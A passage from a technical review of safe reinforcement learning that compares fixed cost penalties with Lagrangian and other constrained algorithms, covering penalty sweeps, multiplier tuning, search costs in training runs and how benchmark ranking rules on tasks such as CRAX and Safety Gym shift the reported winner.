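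The likely reason is that the researchers rescaled the policy update to account for the relative sizes of reward and cost, a technique that Stooke and colleagues introduced to make multipliers easier to tune. The settings listed for a companion experiment suggest that the program re-estimates the scaling factor during training. If so, the effective weight on cost could change even though its coefficient was fixed. In that case, the sweep tests a somewhat better-behaved penalty than the usual fixed-penalty baseline.

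Even with rescaling, the best weight depended on the budget. When the budget fell from 25 to 10, the chosen weight rose from 2.31 to 4.67 on the goal task and from 0.73 to 2.24 on the push task.

The base algorithm also matters. In a preliminary test on the circle task, Spoor and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that learns from stored experience, at 15 constant weights with five seeds each, and found that PPO gave better trade-offs between return and cost. A comparison between a penalty on one algorithm and a multiplier on another could therefore favor either method because of the base algorithms alone.

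### Several penalties at once

A designer needs a penalty weight for each safety rule, and the weights interact. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this in a simple video-game arena where an agent has to reach a goal while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

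For each rule, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps at every combination.

- With the marker rule alone, all seven agents obeyed the rule, and many also navigated well.
- With the marker and lava rules, two of 49 agents obeyed both and navigated well. Their pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1.
- With all three rules, none of 343 agents did.

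The lava rule caused the difference between the first two searches, because avoiding lava makes the goal harder to reach and looking at a marker mostly does not.

The search with three rules is the strongest result against penalties in this literature, since it covers a 100-fold range for each weight. But it doesn't prove that no combination works. Neighbouring weights were about a factor of two apart, and each combination was trained only once, so a good combination could have failed by bad luck. The two successes in the second search were also isolated, which suggests either that the region of good weights is very small or that training is noisy. Repeating a few of the near misses with more seeds would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

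Roy and colleagues then used SAC with a learned multiplier for each rule. They tested five rules one at a time, with five seeds, and each time the agent learned to navigate while obeying the rule. When they imposed all five together and trained for 10 million steps, the agent obeyed the rules but did not learn to reach the goal. It settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a rule. An agent trained with learned multipliers can thus get stuck much as one trained with too severe a penalty can.

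They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then satisfied all the rules and completed the task. It learned faster still when the multiplier for this constraint could also raise the weight on the main reward. The same approach worked with four rules in a larger game world after up to 50 million steps.

Roy and colleagues conclude that constraints are preferable to hand-tuned rewards. Their results support this for a designer with several rules to enforce, because they found a method that works for constraints but not one for penalties. However, the comparison is an uneven test of learned against constant weights. The successful constrained agents trained for longer than the penalised ones and had an extra incentive to reach the goal. The grid search changed only the penalties, and a larger bonus for reaching the goal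 might have helped some of the penalised agents succeed too.

A driving experiment in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) had a similar problem with two penalties. The agent earned reward for speed and lost some for changing lanes and for failing to keep right. A random search over 50 pairs of weights produced cars that were either fast with many violations or slow with few. The same happened with 50 settings that penalised violations in the training loss instead of the reward.

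There may be no weight that selects a policy between fast and idle, as in the altered three-policy example. Training may instead have failed, or the search may have missed a narrow range of good weights. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* treats the loss penalties as a Lagrangian method, but the weights on those penalties did not adapt during training, so the result is not evidence against learned multipliers.

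### Why the same final weight can give different agents

Even if two agents end up with the same weight on cost, the one that started with a heavier penalty may have stopped exploring too soon.

In the first version of the three-policy example, the careful policy scores highest at a weight of 1. Suppose the robot starts with an untrained policy that moves erratically, with a return of 20 and a cost of 60. With a constant weight of 1, this policy scores −40, and the easiest way to improve is to stop moving. With a multiplier of 0, it scores 20 and the idle policy scores 10, so stopping would lower the robot's score, and it may learn to drive fast. When the multiplier later rises to 1, the robot can already reach goals and only has to learn to steer around hazards. The robot trained with the multiplier therefore ends up careful, while the one trained with the constant weight ends up idle, even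 though the final weight is the same.

Tessler and colleagues suggested this mechanism in 2018 to explain their own results, but they did not test it separately.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) comes close to a direct test. The researchers first trained agents with only the parts of the reward that encourage the task, then added the penalties in a second phase. The comparison agents had the full reward throughout. They repeated this at eight penalty weights from 0 to 1, with a million training steps each, using both SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3.

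The agents that learned the task first earned more task reward than the comparison agents while scoring about the same on the penalised behaviour, and their advantage grew with the penalty weight. Since the final weights were equal, the difference must come from the order of training. The second phase had no budget and no learned multiplier, so a designer could get this benefit from a fixed penalty by switching it on late. The drawback is that nothing discourages unsafe behaviour during the first phase of training.

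In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide simpler evidence that large penalties slow learning. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava, and a quarter of its moves were random. The researchers varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. The agent needed more training to settle on a policy when the penalty was large, but learned unsafe policies when it was small. The agent did not use a neural network, so the instabilities of deep learning cannot explain the delay.

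### Does this explain the sweep?

Spoor and colleagues attribute the learned multiplier's wins to its very different course of training. But the idea that it wins by starting at zero fits the speed-limit tasks poorly, because the multiplier there started at 1.0. At a budget of 25, the constant weights for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant were between 1.11 and 1.28, so both kinds of agent began with similar weights on cost.

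The simpler explanation on these tasks is still that the constant weights were too high for the budget. The multiplier could also have fallen early in training, because an untrained robot is too slow to break a speed limit and would stay under the budget. But for the same reason, a constant penalty would hardly affect the robot until it had learned to run.

Early penalties matter more in navigation, where an untrained robot can run straight into a hazard. A clean test would be to record the multiplier's values during a successful run and train a new agent with the same sequence, without feedback from its own cost. A second agent could train at the final value throughout. If the replayed sequence did as well as the original and the constant value did worse, the benefit would come from how the weight changed during training. If the replayed sequence did worse than the original, the benefit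 would come from reacting to each agent's own behaviour. Spoor and colleagues plotted the multipliers alongside return and cost, but these plots can't separate the two effects.

Users of these algorithms can also change the multiplier's starting value, and often do so without much thought. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of the software that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that a large initial multiplier or step size may lead to low reward, while smaller values may lead to violations. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods* from SafePO, another library, starts the multiplier at 0.001. An agent that starts at 0.001 learns almost unpenalised for a long period, while one that starts at 1.0 may not, even though both are called PPO-Lagrangian.

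Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use a multiplier that has no influence on training at all. Their network learns by imitating recorded training histories, and its parameters are then frozen. When it meets a new task, the multiplier changes how likely it is to take each action:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp( −λ × predicted cost )

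The multiplier starts at zero and adjusts after each episode in the usual way. The model with the multiplier had a lower mean cost than an otherwise similar model without it in all five test environments, and a lower mean final return in four. One would expect this trade-off from any penalty. Because the network had already learned how to act by the time the penalty took effect, the penalty could not improve its training.

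### When a changing weight does harm

The past behaviour stored in a multiplier can also hinder training. Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with an achievable one for another 2.5 million. The ordinary multiplier grew throughout the first period. Eventually the agent's predictions of future reward and cost diverged and its performance collapsed. Training remained stable when the researchers normalised the multipliers so that the weights on reward and cost always summed to 1.

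A moderate constant penalty would have avoided this problem because its weight would have been the same before and after the change. The situation is artificial, but a rule that takes a long time to learn has a similar effect, because the multiplier keeps growing while the agent searches for a policy that obeys the rule.

A more common complaint about learned multipliers is that they oscillate. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute frequent violations with both ordinary and PID multipliers to sensitivity to their settings and to the delay between a change in cost and the response. They use another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, and report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost. These are improvements in safety, not return. Gains of this size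 imply that ordinary learned multipliers can fall well short of what adaptation could achieve, so a constant weight that beats one of them may not beat the best constrained algorithm.

PID control does not reliably solve the problem either. In the speed-limit results above, it exceeded the budget in three of eight cases, compared with one for the ordinary Lagrangian method. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with no derivative term, so a better-tuned controller might have done better. *LOCU* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, also describes training as sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and to how fast it changes relative to the policy.

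Changes that damp the multiplier's oscillation reduce violations, which is fairly direct evidence that the oscillation is harmful. It is less clear whether oscillation lowers an agent's return by the end of training. A constant penalty weight avoids the feedback that causes oscillation, but its results in the sweep were no steadier from run to run at the loose budget.

### A penalty estimated from the task

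*ROSARL* estimates a penalty meant to make unsafe events as rare as possible, not to meet a budget. The algorithm tracks the highest and lowest future rewards the agent has predicted. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces its normal reward with the lowest prediction minus the highest. If predictions have ranged from 0 to 20, for example, the reward for an unsafe step is −20.

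Nangue Tasse and colleagues added this penalty to TRPO and compared it with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, running each algorithm with ten seeds. They used a harder version of PointGoal1, a Safety Gym navigation task. In this version, touching a hazard ends the episode. Agents trained with the estimated penalty had far fewer failures than those trained with either constrained algorithm. Their return was lower, but they still learned to reach the goal. The constrained agents took risky routes that earned reward quickly and often ended in a hazard.

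The researchers gave the constrained algorithms a cost budget of zero, which they found worked best. They also tried a budget of 25, but it has no effect in this version of the task because episodes end at the first hazard and so have a cost of at most 1. The constrained agents therefore failed a fair but demanding test.

In the original PointGoal1, the episode continues when the robot drives through a hazard. The constrained algorithms had their usual budget of 25. The estimated penalty again led to fewer violations during training than TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but the agent struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that their theory assumes unsafe states end the episode, which they don't do in this environment.

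The way the penalty is calculated suggests a more specific cause. The penalty for each step in a hazard is the gap between the robot's highest and lowest predictions of what it will earn. If the penalty is 20 and the robot spends ten steps crossing a hazard, it loses 200. If it still expects to earn 20 afterwards, its prediction at the edge of the hazard may fall to −180. The gap is then 200, so the robot loses 2,000 on its next ten-step crossing. This escalation would make almost any route near a hazard look worse than staying away from the goal. The penalty cannot build up as quickly when the episode ends at the first hazard, because the robot receives it only once.

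The result is a counterexample to the idea that constrained algorithms are always safer than penalties. It is weaker evidence of how well a penalty can serve a designer who accepts 25 unsafe steps per episode. The same group's follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps the rule based on the highest and lowest predictions and adds no settings to tune. The earlier paper, *ROSARL*, suggested scaling the estimated penalty down where some unsafe behaviour is tolerable, but the designer would then have to choose the scaling factor, which is effectively a penalty weight.

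## Is a penalty weight harder to tune than a constrained algorithm?

The well-tuned weights in the previous section took many training runs to find. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the March 2026 revision of their penalty sweep, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents at 25 weights on every task. Constrained algorithms also have settings to choose, so which approach is easier to tune depends on how many training runs each search needs and what happens when a setting is wrong.

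### The wrong problem, or the right problem solved badly

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a poorly chosen penalty weight makes training solve the wrong problem, because the weight determines which problem is being solved. The step size for a multiplier only affects how well training solves the right problem.

They add that a weight has no obvious starting value and often affects the result nonlinearly, whereas a budget is in the same units as the cost and transfers more easily between tasks.

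This describes the mathematics fairly, but it matters less to someone who has to use the trained agent. If the step size is too small, the multiplier may not reach the necessary value before training ends. The agent then breaks the limit, as it would with a weight that was too low. A designer who tunes a weight also usually has a limit in mind and can compare it with the measured cost after each run. The practical claim is that a wide range of step sizes should work, but only a narrow range of weights.

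### Twenty values on one grid

Ramirez and colleagues tested this in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and does not have to explore. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They used the same 20 values as penalty weights in one sweep and as multiplier step sizes in another. The values were zero and 19 numbers from 0.0001 to 100, each about 2.15 times the one before. The next table shows some of the results.

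| Value | Penalty: probability | Penalty: accuracy | Lagrangian: probability | Lagrangian: accuracy | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% | 1.63 |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 1.86 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 1.83 |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 1.83 |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 1.83 |

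Fifteen of the step sizes brought the model to within one percentage point of the target, but none of the penalty weights did. The six largest weights exceeded the requirement, and the best of them was ten points less accurate than the Lagrangian method.

In a footnote, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep "may well find" a working weight between 1 and 2.15. Almost every successful Lagrangian run ended with a multiplier of 1.83, so a penalised run with that weight would probably have reached the same solution. The experiment is good evidence that step sizes can be tuned on a much coarser grid than weights can. But each run took about five seconds, so the experiment doesn't show that finding a suitable weight takes much computation.

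The task was also easy for a learned multiplier because every update used the exact value of the constraint, whereas an RL algorithm has to estimate that value from a batch of noisy episodes.

The ordinary multiplier update fails on their one-variable example with cos x and sin x, where it either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tested, but only after adding a proportional term to damp the oscillation. They set its coefficient to 40 and the step size to 0.3. In theory, training that starts close enough to the solution can converge with any damping coefficient above some threshold, so the coefficient may not need precise tuning either. Still, they acknowledge that damping adds settings, and that having to tune these for every new problem discourages people from using constrained methods.

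### Searching by halves

If a higher weight always means a lower cost, a designer can search for the weight by bisection instead of trying every value on a fixed grid. The search starts with one weight that is too low and one that is too high. Each new run uses a weight halfway between the two and rules out half of the remaining range.

Ramirez and colleagues used this method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network could keep at most 50% of its connections active, and the search stopped when the active share was within one percentage point of 50%.

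| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs, or about 57 minutes at the reported time of just over eight minutes per run. The paper cites earlier work showing that a constrained method can solve the problem in one run, which takes less than 2% longer than a penalised run.

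However, the second run had already met the limit. Ramirez and colleagues write that its extra sparsity reduced its performance, but its training accuracy was within 0.03 points of every other run's. Accuracy on new images might have differed more. The seventh run, which ended the search, was slightly over the limit. Most of the seven runs were therefore used to get close to 50%, which matters only if being further below the limit is a disadvantage.

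The length of such a search is easy to estimate. After the first two runs, the number of further runs is at most about:

log₂( ln(highest weight / lowest weight) / ln(width) )

The width is the largest acceptable weight divided by the smallest. By interpolation between the table's rows, weights from about 0.21 to 0.24 would land within one point of the target, so the width is about 1.13. The starting weights differ by a factor of 1,000, so the formula gives about six further runs; the search took five. If they had differed by a factor of a million, the search would have needed only one more run. Not knowing the right order of magnitude is therefore a small problem, provided that the designer searches by bisection. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a weight of 1 was too low for the ant and 5 was too high, so the next weight to try would have been about 2.2.

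Bisection is riskier in RL because the cost can vary widely between runs at the same weight. On the Hopper task with a budget of 400, Spoor and colleagues trained agents at their chosen constant weight, and the agents' costs had a standard deviation of 199. If a weight gave an average cost of 300 with the same spread, and costs followed a bell curve, about 31% of single runs would exceed 400. A designer who saw one of these runs would raise the weight and discard the lower weights, which include the right one. Averaging five seeds cuts the chance of this mistake to about 13%, but each step of the search then takes five times as many runs.

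The search also relies on cost falling steadily as the weight rises. Spoor and colleagues found that it did on all eight of their tasks, after they averaged ten seeds and smoothed the curves. By contrast, *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) found that feasibility neither improved nor worsened steadily as a penalty weight rose in steps from 100 to 1,000. Those runs all used the same seed, so chance could explain the pattern, but a designer who ran one seed per weight would face the same uncertainty.

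One source of difficulty, the units of the reward, has a partial remedy that works for both approaches. The rescaling that Stooke and colleagues introduced for learned multipliers, and that Spoor and colleagues also applied to constant weights, updates the policy in the direction:

(1 − u) × return gradient − u × β × cost gradient, where u = λ / (1 + λ)

The factor β is the length of the return gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, so at λ = 1 return and cost have equal influence whatever their units. If every reward doubles, β doubles too, so the same λ gives the same balance. The formula does not contain the budget, so a designer can use it with a fixed penalty and start searching for λ near 1.

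### What the settings do in reinforcement learning

Tomilin and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of these tests in RL. They varied the settings of several constrained algorithms on the easiest levels of three CRAX tasks (Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach). They changed one setting at a time and trained three seeds for each value.

One sweep covered the safety settings, such as the multiplier step size in PPO-Lagrangian and the proportional and integral gains in the PID method. The other covered settings shared with ordinary PPO, including the learning rate, the clip range and the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the policy is rewarded for varied actions. The next table gives the lowest and highest results on Point Push, with a budget of 25.

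| Method | Return, safety settings | Cost, safety settings | Return, shared settings | Cost, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.7 to 39.4 | 24.9 to 25.2 | 4.7 to 81.2 | 24.6 to 25.1 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 20.8 to 38.2 | 23.5 to 25.9 | 4.0 to 81.4 | 21.1 to 25.2 |
| FOCOPS | 36.0 to 71.2 | 24.0 to 25.4 | 29.3 to 53.5 | 24.2 to 26.4 |
| P3O | 28.8 to 63.3 | 22.5 to 26.2 | 9.8 to 82.1 | 24.6 to 25.9 |
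| PPOSauté | −26.4 to 54.7 | 4.0 to 84.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

For the first three methods, the cost stayed close to the budget almost regardless of the settings. In the shared sweep, PPO-Lagrangian's return varied by a factor of 17 while its cost changed by half a unit. Costs were less consistent on Reacher Reach, where PPO-Lagrangian's rose to 28.3 at the largest multiplier step size and to 32.0 without the entropy reward, and P3O's reached 49.8 at a low learning rate.

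The settings that most affected return were unrelated to safety. Lowering PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2, and the PID method and P3O improved by similar amounts. A designer who uses a fixed penalty also has to choose a clip range, so both approaches require this tuning.

The stable costs are still an advantage of constrained algorithms. A designer can adjust the clip range or learning rate of PPO-Lagrangian to improve its return and expect the cost to stay near 25. With a fixed penalty, an agent that becomes better at pushing the block may also run into hazards more or less often, and the designer may have to search for a new weight after each adjustment. This is a prediction, because neither sweep included a fixed penalty.

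PPOSauté shows that not all constrained algorithms are easy to tune. It gives the agent the remaining budget as an input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out. On Point Push, raising the budget's discount factor from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the cost from 84.5 to 4.0, but also cut the return from 54.7 to −5.1. A fixed penalty fails in much the same way when its weight is too low or too high.

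The sweeps also leave out the values most likely to cause trouble. For PPO-Lagrangian, Tomilin and colleagues tried multiplier step sizes of 3 (their default), 10 and 30, but nothing smaller, even though the smallest step sizes were the ones that failed in the classification experiment. They also did not vary the multiplier's starting value, the other setting that OmniSafe's documentation warns about.

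Three seeds are too few to measure the effect of the safety settings on return. With default settings and 500 million training steps, P3O's return on Reacher Reach was 31.4 in the three-seed safety sweep and 98.6 in the ten-seed main experiment. That gap is wider than the one between its best and worst settings in the sweep, which returned 76.5 and 31.4. The effect of the clip range on Point Push is more believable because it appeared in three algorithms.

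### A tuning bill

Tomilin and colleagues report that one PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in CRAX takes 13 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. They also found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Testing seven penalty weights with five seeds each would therefore take 35 runs, or about 7.6 hours. A Lagrangian method that needs no tuning would take five runs, or 65 minutes.

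The sevenfold difference depends on two assumptions: that one method needs a full sweep and that the other needs no tuning. The next table varies both, counting every run as 13 minutes.

| Search | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method, default settings | 5 | 1.1 hours |
| Seven weights with one seed each, then four more seeds at the best weight | 11 | 2.4 hours |
| Lagrangian method, three step sizes | 15 | 3.3 hours |
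| Seven weights | 35 | 7.6 hours |
| PID method, three values for each gain, changing one at a time | 35 | 7.6 hours |
| Lagrangian method, three step sizes with three starting multipliers | 45 | 9.8 hours |

A careful search over a Lagrangian method's settings can thus take more computation than a penalty sweep. The CRAX results suggest that a designer who only wants to meet the budget can often skip that search, at least with PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. A designer using a fixed penalty still needs to try several weights, since a weight chosen without trial runs rarely brought the cost near the budget in either CRAX or the Doom tasks.

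Somebody had to find default values that work across tasks, and those values may not work in a new setting. Kwon and colleagues designed their adaptive multiplier so that nobody has to choose its value for each task, but they still used training tasks to set an upper limit on it separately for each environment.

Runs outside CRAX can take far more computing time. Spoor and colleagues report about 23 processor-core hours per run. Testing their 25 weights with ten seeds each takes 250 runs and 5,750 core-hours per task, compared with ten runs and 230 core-hours for the Lagrangian method at one budget. Few designers would need to test so many weights, but even seven weights with five seeds each would take about 800 core-hours.

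### Several budgets

A Lagrangian method needs new runs for each budget the designer wants to consider. A penalty sweep trains its agents without a budget, so the same agents can be checked against every budget. With five seeds per setting, a sweep of seven weights takes as many runs as a Lagrangian method trained for seven budgets.

The sweep saves work only if its agents end up close enough to the budgets of interest. Spoor and colleagues used one sweep for two budgets per task, but the weights they wanted lay between those they had tried, so they trained ten new agents at each chosen weight. The Lagrangian method needed the same number of runs for each budget, so under this procedure the sweep only adds work, however many budgets there are.

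Trying a range of penalty weights can also help the designer choose a budget. Calian and colleagues describe a product manager who wants to improve one measure without letting another drop by more than "approximately X%". A constrained algorithm would simply use that guess as its budget. On Spoor and colleagues' circle task, return falls steeply when the cost goes below about 20 but hardly rises when it goes above, so a designer who had picked a budget of 10 might reconsider after seeing the curve. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO-Lagrangian at budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the default budget of 25 lost much more return than loosening it gained.

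### Several rules

With more than one rule, a full grid of weights quickly takes too long to test. Seven weights for each of two rules make 49 combinations, which would take 53 hours with five seeds and 13 minutes per run. Three rules make 343 combinations and would take more than 15 days. Roy and colleagues used this grid in their video-game arena, with one run per combination. A Lagrangian method adds one multiplier per rule and adjusts them all within the same run.

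But a grid is the least efficient way to search. After each training run, a designer could raise the weight of every rule the agent broke and lower the weight of every rule it obeyed with room to spare, so the number of runs would not have to multiply with each new rule. This is the Lagrangian update done by hand, once per training run instead of once per batch of episodes. It would be slower than the automatic version, but each adjustment would be based on a fully trained agent rather than one still changing. None of the comparisons of penalties and constraints tested this procedure, so the exponential growth of the grid is a weaker argument against fixed penalties than it appears.

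### When failed runs do damage

A bad weight wastes computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot every run that is too unsafe also causes wear or damage to the machine and its surroundings. Stooke and colleagues give this as one reason to limit violations during training. The number and order of the runs therefore matter more on a physical robot.

Bisection starts with a weight that is too low, so at least one run is meant to be unsafe. A more cautious designer could start with a high weight and lower it gradually. In the three-policy example, a weight of 5 leads to the idle policy and a weight of 2.5 to the careful one. The search would end after two runs without training a robot to prefer the fast policy, although either robot might still hit hazards while learning.

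A Lagrangian method may need only one run, but if its multiplier starts at zero, that run begins with no penalty. On the first level of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O all exceeded the budget during training but met it by the end. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget. A fair comparison for hardware would count the unsafe events in every run of each search, including the failed ones, and no published comparison does this.

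Kwon and colleagues apply the penalty weight after training, so testing a new value takes one episode instead of a training run. They also prove that, for a given history of interaction, raising the weight never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. This expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across the actions the agent might take, so a larger weight changes nothing if every available action has the same predicted cost. The actual cost of an episode can still rise, because different actions lead the agent into different situations and the network predicts the cost of only one step at a time.

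## How much of the reported advantage comes from evaluation choices?

Even when both sides have been tuned with care, a comparison can favour one of them because of which methods researchers include, how they rank them, what budgets they set, how many seeds they run and when they measure cost. CRAX, which has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, is useful for checking how much these choices matter. Tomilin and colleagues published the return and cost of every method in all 24 cases, so anyone can rank the methods again under a different rule.

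### Which methods to include

Papers that propose a constrained algorithm tend to compare it with other constrained algorithms. Gao and colleagues tested EPO this way, which penalises large violations more steeply than small ones. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) did the same for IP3O, a variant of P3O whose penalty fades out gradually below the budget. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) did so for a version of TRPO in which every update must achieve a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction.

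| New algorithm | Constrained baselines |
|---|---|
| EPO | PPO-Lagrangian, APPO, CPO, IPO, P3O |
| IP3O | PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS, IPO, P3O |
| SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO, PCPO, C-TRPO, CUP, FOCOPS, P3O |

APPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra term to damp oscillation, and C-TRPO is related to CPO. None of the baselines uses a fixed penalty. Belouadah and colleagues describe the methods that compete with their algorithm, CSPO, as primal-dual and penalty-based, but their examples of penalty-based methods, P3O and IPO, both take a budget as input.

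Leaving out a fixed-penalty baseline favours constrained algorithms, because readers may assume that a method that beats ten of them also beats anything simpler. The IP3O experiments could easily have included this baseline. IP3O minimises PPO's loss plus 20 times a function of the difference between the predicted cost and the budget. The function is linear above the budget and flattens out below it. If it stayed linear below the budget, the method would be a fixed penalty. Hazra and colleagues argue that rewarding ever lower costs makes an agent too cautious to reach its goal, but they do not test this.

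A fixed-penalty comparison would have been especially informative in the SB-TRPO experiments, where the budget was zero. With a zero budget, multipliers can only rise, as in the zero-budget version of HASARD. Wagner and colleagues point out that this makes the results highly sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. Critics of fixed penalties likewise object that results are sensitive to the penalty weight.

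The new algorithms also tend to get more tuning than their rivals. Hazra and colleagues chose a different value of IP3O's main safety setting for each of three benchmark suites (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0). At 0.1, the agent often broke the limit but earned much more reward. Wagner and colleagues used one value of their safety setting on every task and reported results for a range of others, but left the baselines at the SafePO library's default settings. These choices favour the new algorithm over older constrained algorithms, so they are not direct evidence about fixed penalties.

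CRAX includes a fixed-penalty agent, but its weight was not tuned, whereas the constrained agents received the same budget that was later used to decide whether they passed. This is a reasonable model of a designer who can make only one attempt, but it makes penalties look worse than they are for a designer who can make several.

### What counts as winning

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, although they note that other rules suit other situations. The next table compares the fixed penalty with PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX under five ranking rules and shows the number of cases in which each method ranks higher.

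| Rule | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher return, ignoring cost | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Feasible before infeasible, then higher return | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| Higher return, only where both are feasible | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Higher return after scaling down to the budget | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Higher return and lower cost | 4 | 1 | 19 |

The first rule is useless for judging safety, but it helps explain the others. The fixed penalty exceeded the budget in 12 cases, and in all 12 it earned a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian, though by only 0.3 on the first level of Point Push. Much of its extra return therefore came with extra cost. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, the fixed penalty loses in all 12 cases.

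The third rule drops those 12 failures, which favours the penalty. It also drops the first level of Point Circle, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 25.3. In the 11 remaining cases, the rule gives no credit for unused budget, which favours PPO-Lagrangian because the fixed penalty had the lower cost in nine of them.

The fourth rule gives partial credit to an agent that exceeds the budget by mixing it with a switched-off robot, as in the Safety-Gymnasium example. A return of 40 at a cost of 50 becomes a return of 20 at a cost of 25. Under this rule, the fixed penalty moves ahead on the two harder levels of Reacher Reach and Spider Lift and on the second level of Humanoid Height. It still loses badly on Point Push, where its level 2 return shrinks from 40.1 to 3.0, compared with 10.9 for PPO-Lagrangian.

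The last rule is the only one that doesn't need a budget, because it counts an agent as better only if it has both a higher return and a lower cost. By this rule, the penalty did better in four cases and the constrained algorithm in one, while 19 were undecided. In most cases, the two methods made different trade-offs between return and cost.

If the budget is a real requirement, the second rule is the right one. The score of 19 to 5 then shows that an untuned weight usually leads to the wrong trade-off, not that PPO-Lagrangian learns better policies in 19 of 24 cases.

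The comparison also depends on which Lagrangian method is used. The fixed penalty and the PID method were both feasible in 11 cases, and the penalty earned more reward in six of them. A paper with the PID method as its only constrained baseline could therefore report that a fixed penalty earns more reward in most cases where both are feasible, while a paper that used PPO-Lagrangian instead could report the opposite.

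Wagner and colleagues' results show how far a ranking can move on a single task. They report each agent's return, its safety probability (the share of episodes with no violation at all) and its "safe reward", which is the average return after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero. On the harder version of Point Goal:

- CUP has the highest return, 7.2, but is safe in only 15% of episodes.
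- FOCOPS has the highest safe reward, 2.2, and is safe in 34% of episodes.
- SB-TRPO has the highest safe reward, 1.6, among agents that are safe in at least half of their episodes.
- C-TRPO has the highest safety probability, 88%, and a return of −2.5.

Wagner and colleagues highlight the best safe reward only among agents that pass the 50% test, so SB-TRPO wins. That rule is sensible for someone who wants both safety and performance, but with a 30% threshold FOCOPS would have won. Safe reward also counts unsafe episodes as zero, which improves the score of agents with negative returns. On Point Push, for example, the PID method's average return was −3.4 but its safe reward was −2.7.

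Safety probability does provide information that average cost leaves out. On Car Circle, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22, which would meet a budget of 25. But 86% of its episodes had no cost at all, so the unsafe ones averaged about 157. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the harm comes from gradual wear or from a single bad episode.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses an even stricter standard, requiring every state on every trajectory to be safe from every starting point of interest. It classes Lagrangian methods among those that don't formally guarantee this. Fixed penalties don't guarantee it either, so neither side of the comparison would meet the standard.

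### Near misses

Tomilin and colleagues call an agent safe if its average cost is below 25. In CRAX, this strict cut-off hurts constrained algorithms more than it hurts the fixed penalty. The next table shows how many of 24 cases each method passes with and without a tolerance of 2.

| Method | Cost below 25 | Cost of 27 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 |
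| PID-Lagrangian | 19 | 24 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 |
| P3O | 17 | 21 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 |
| PPOSauté | 6 | 6 |

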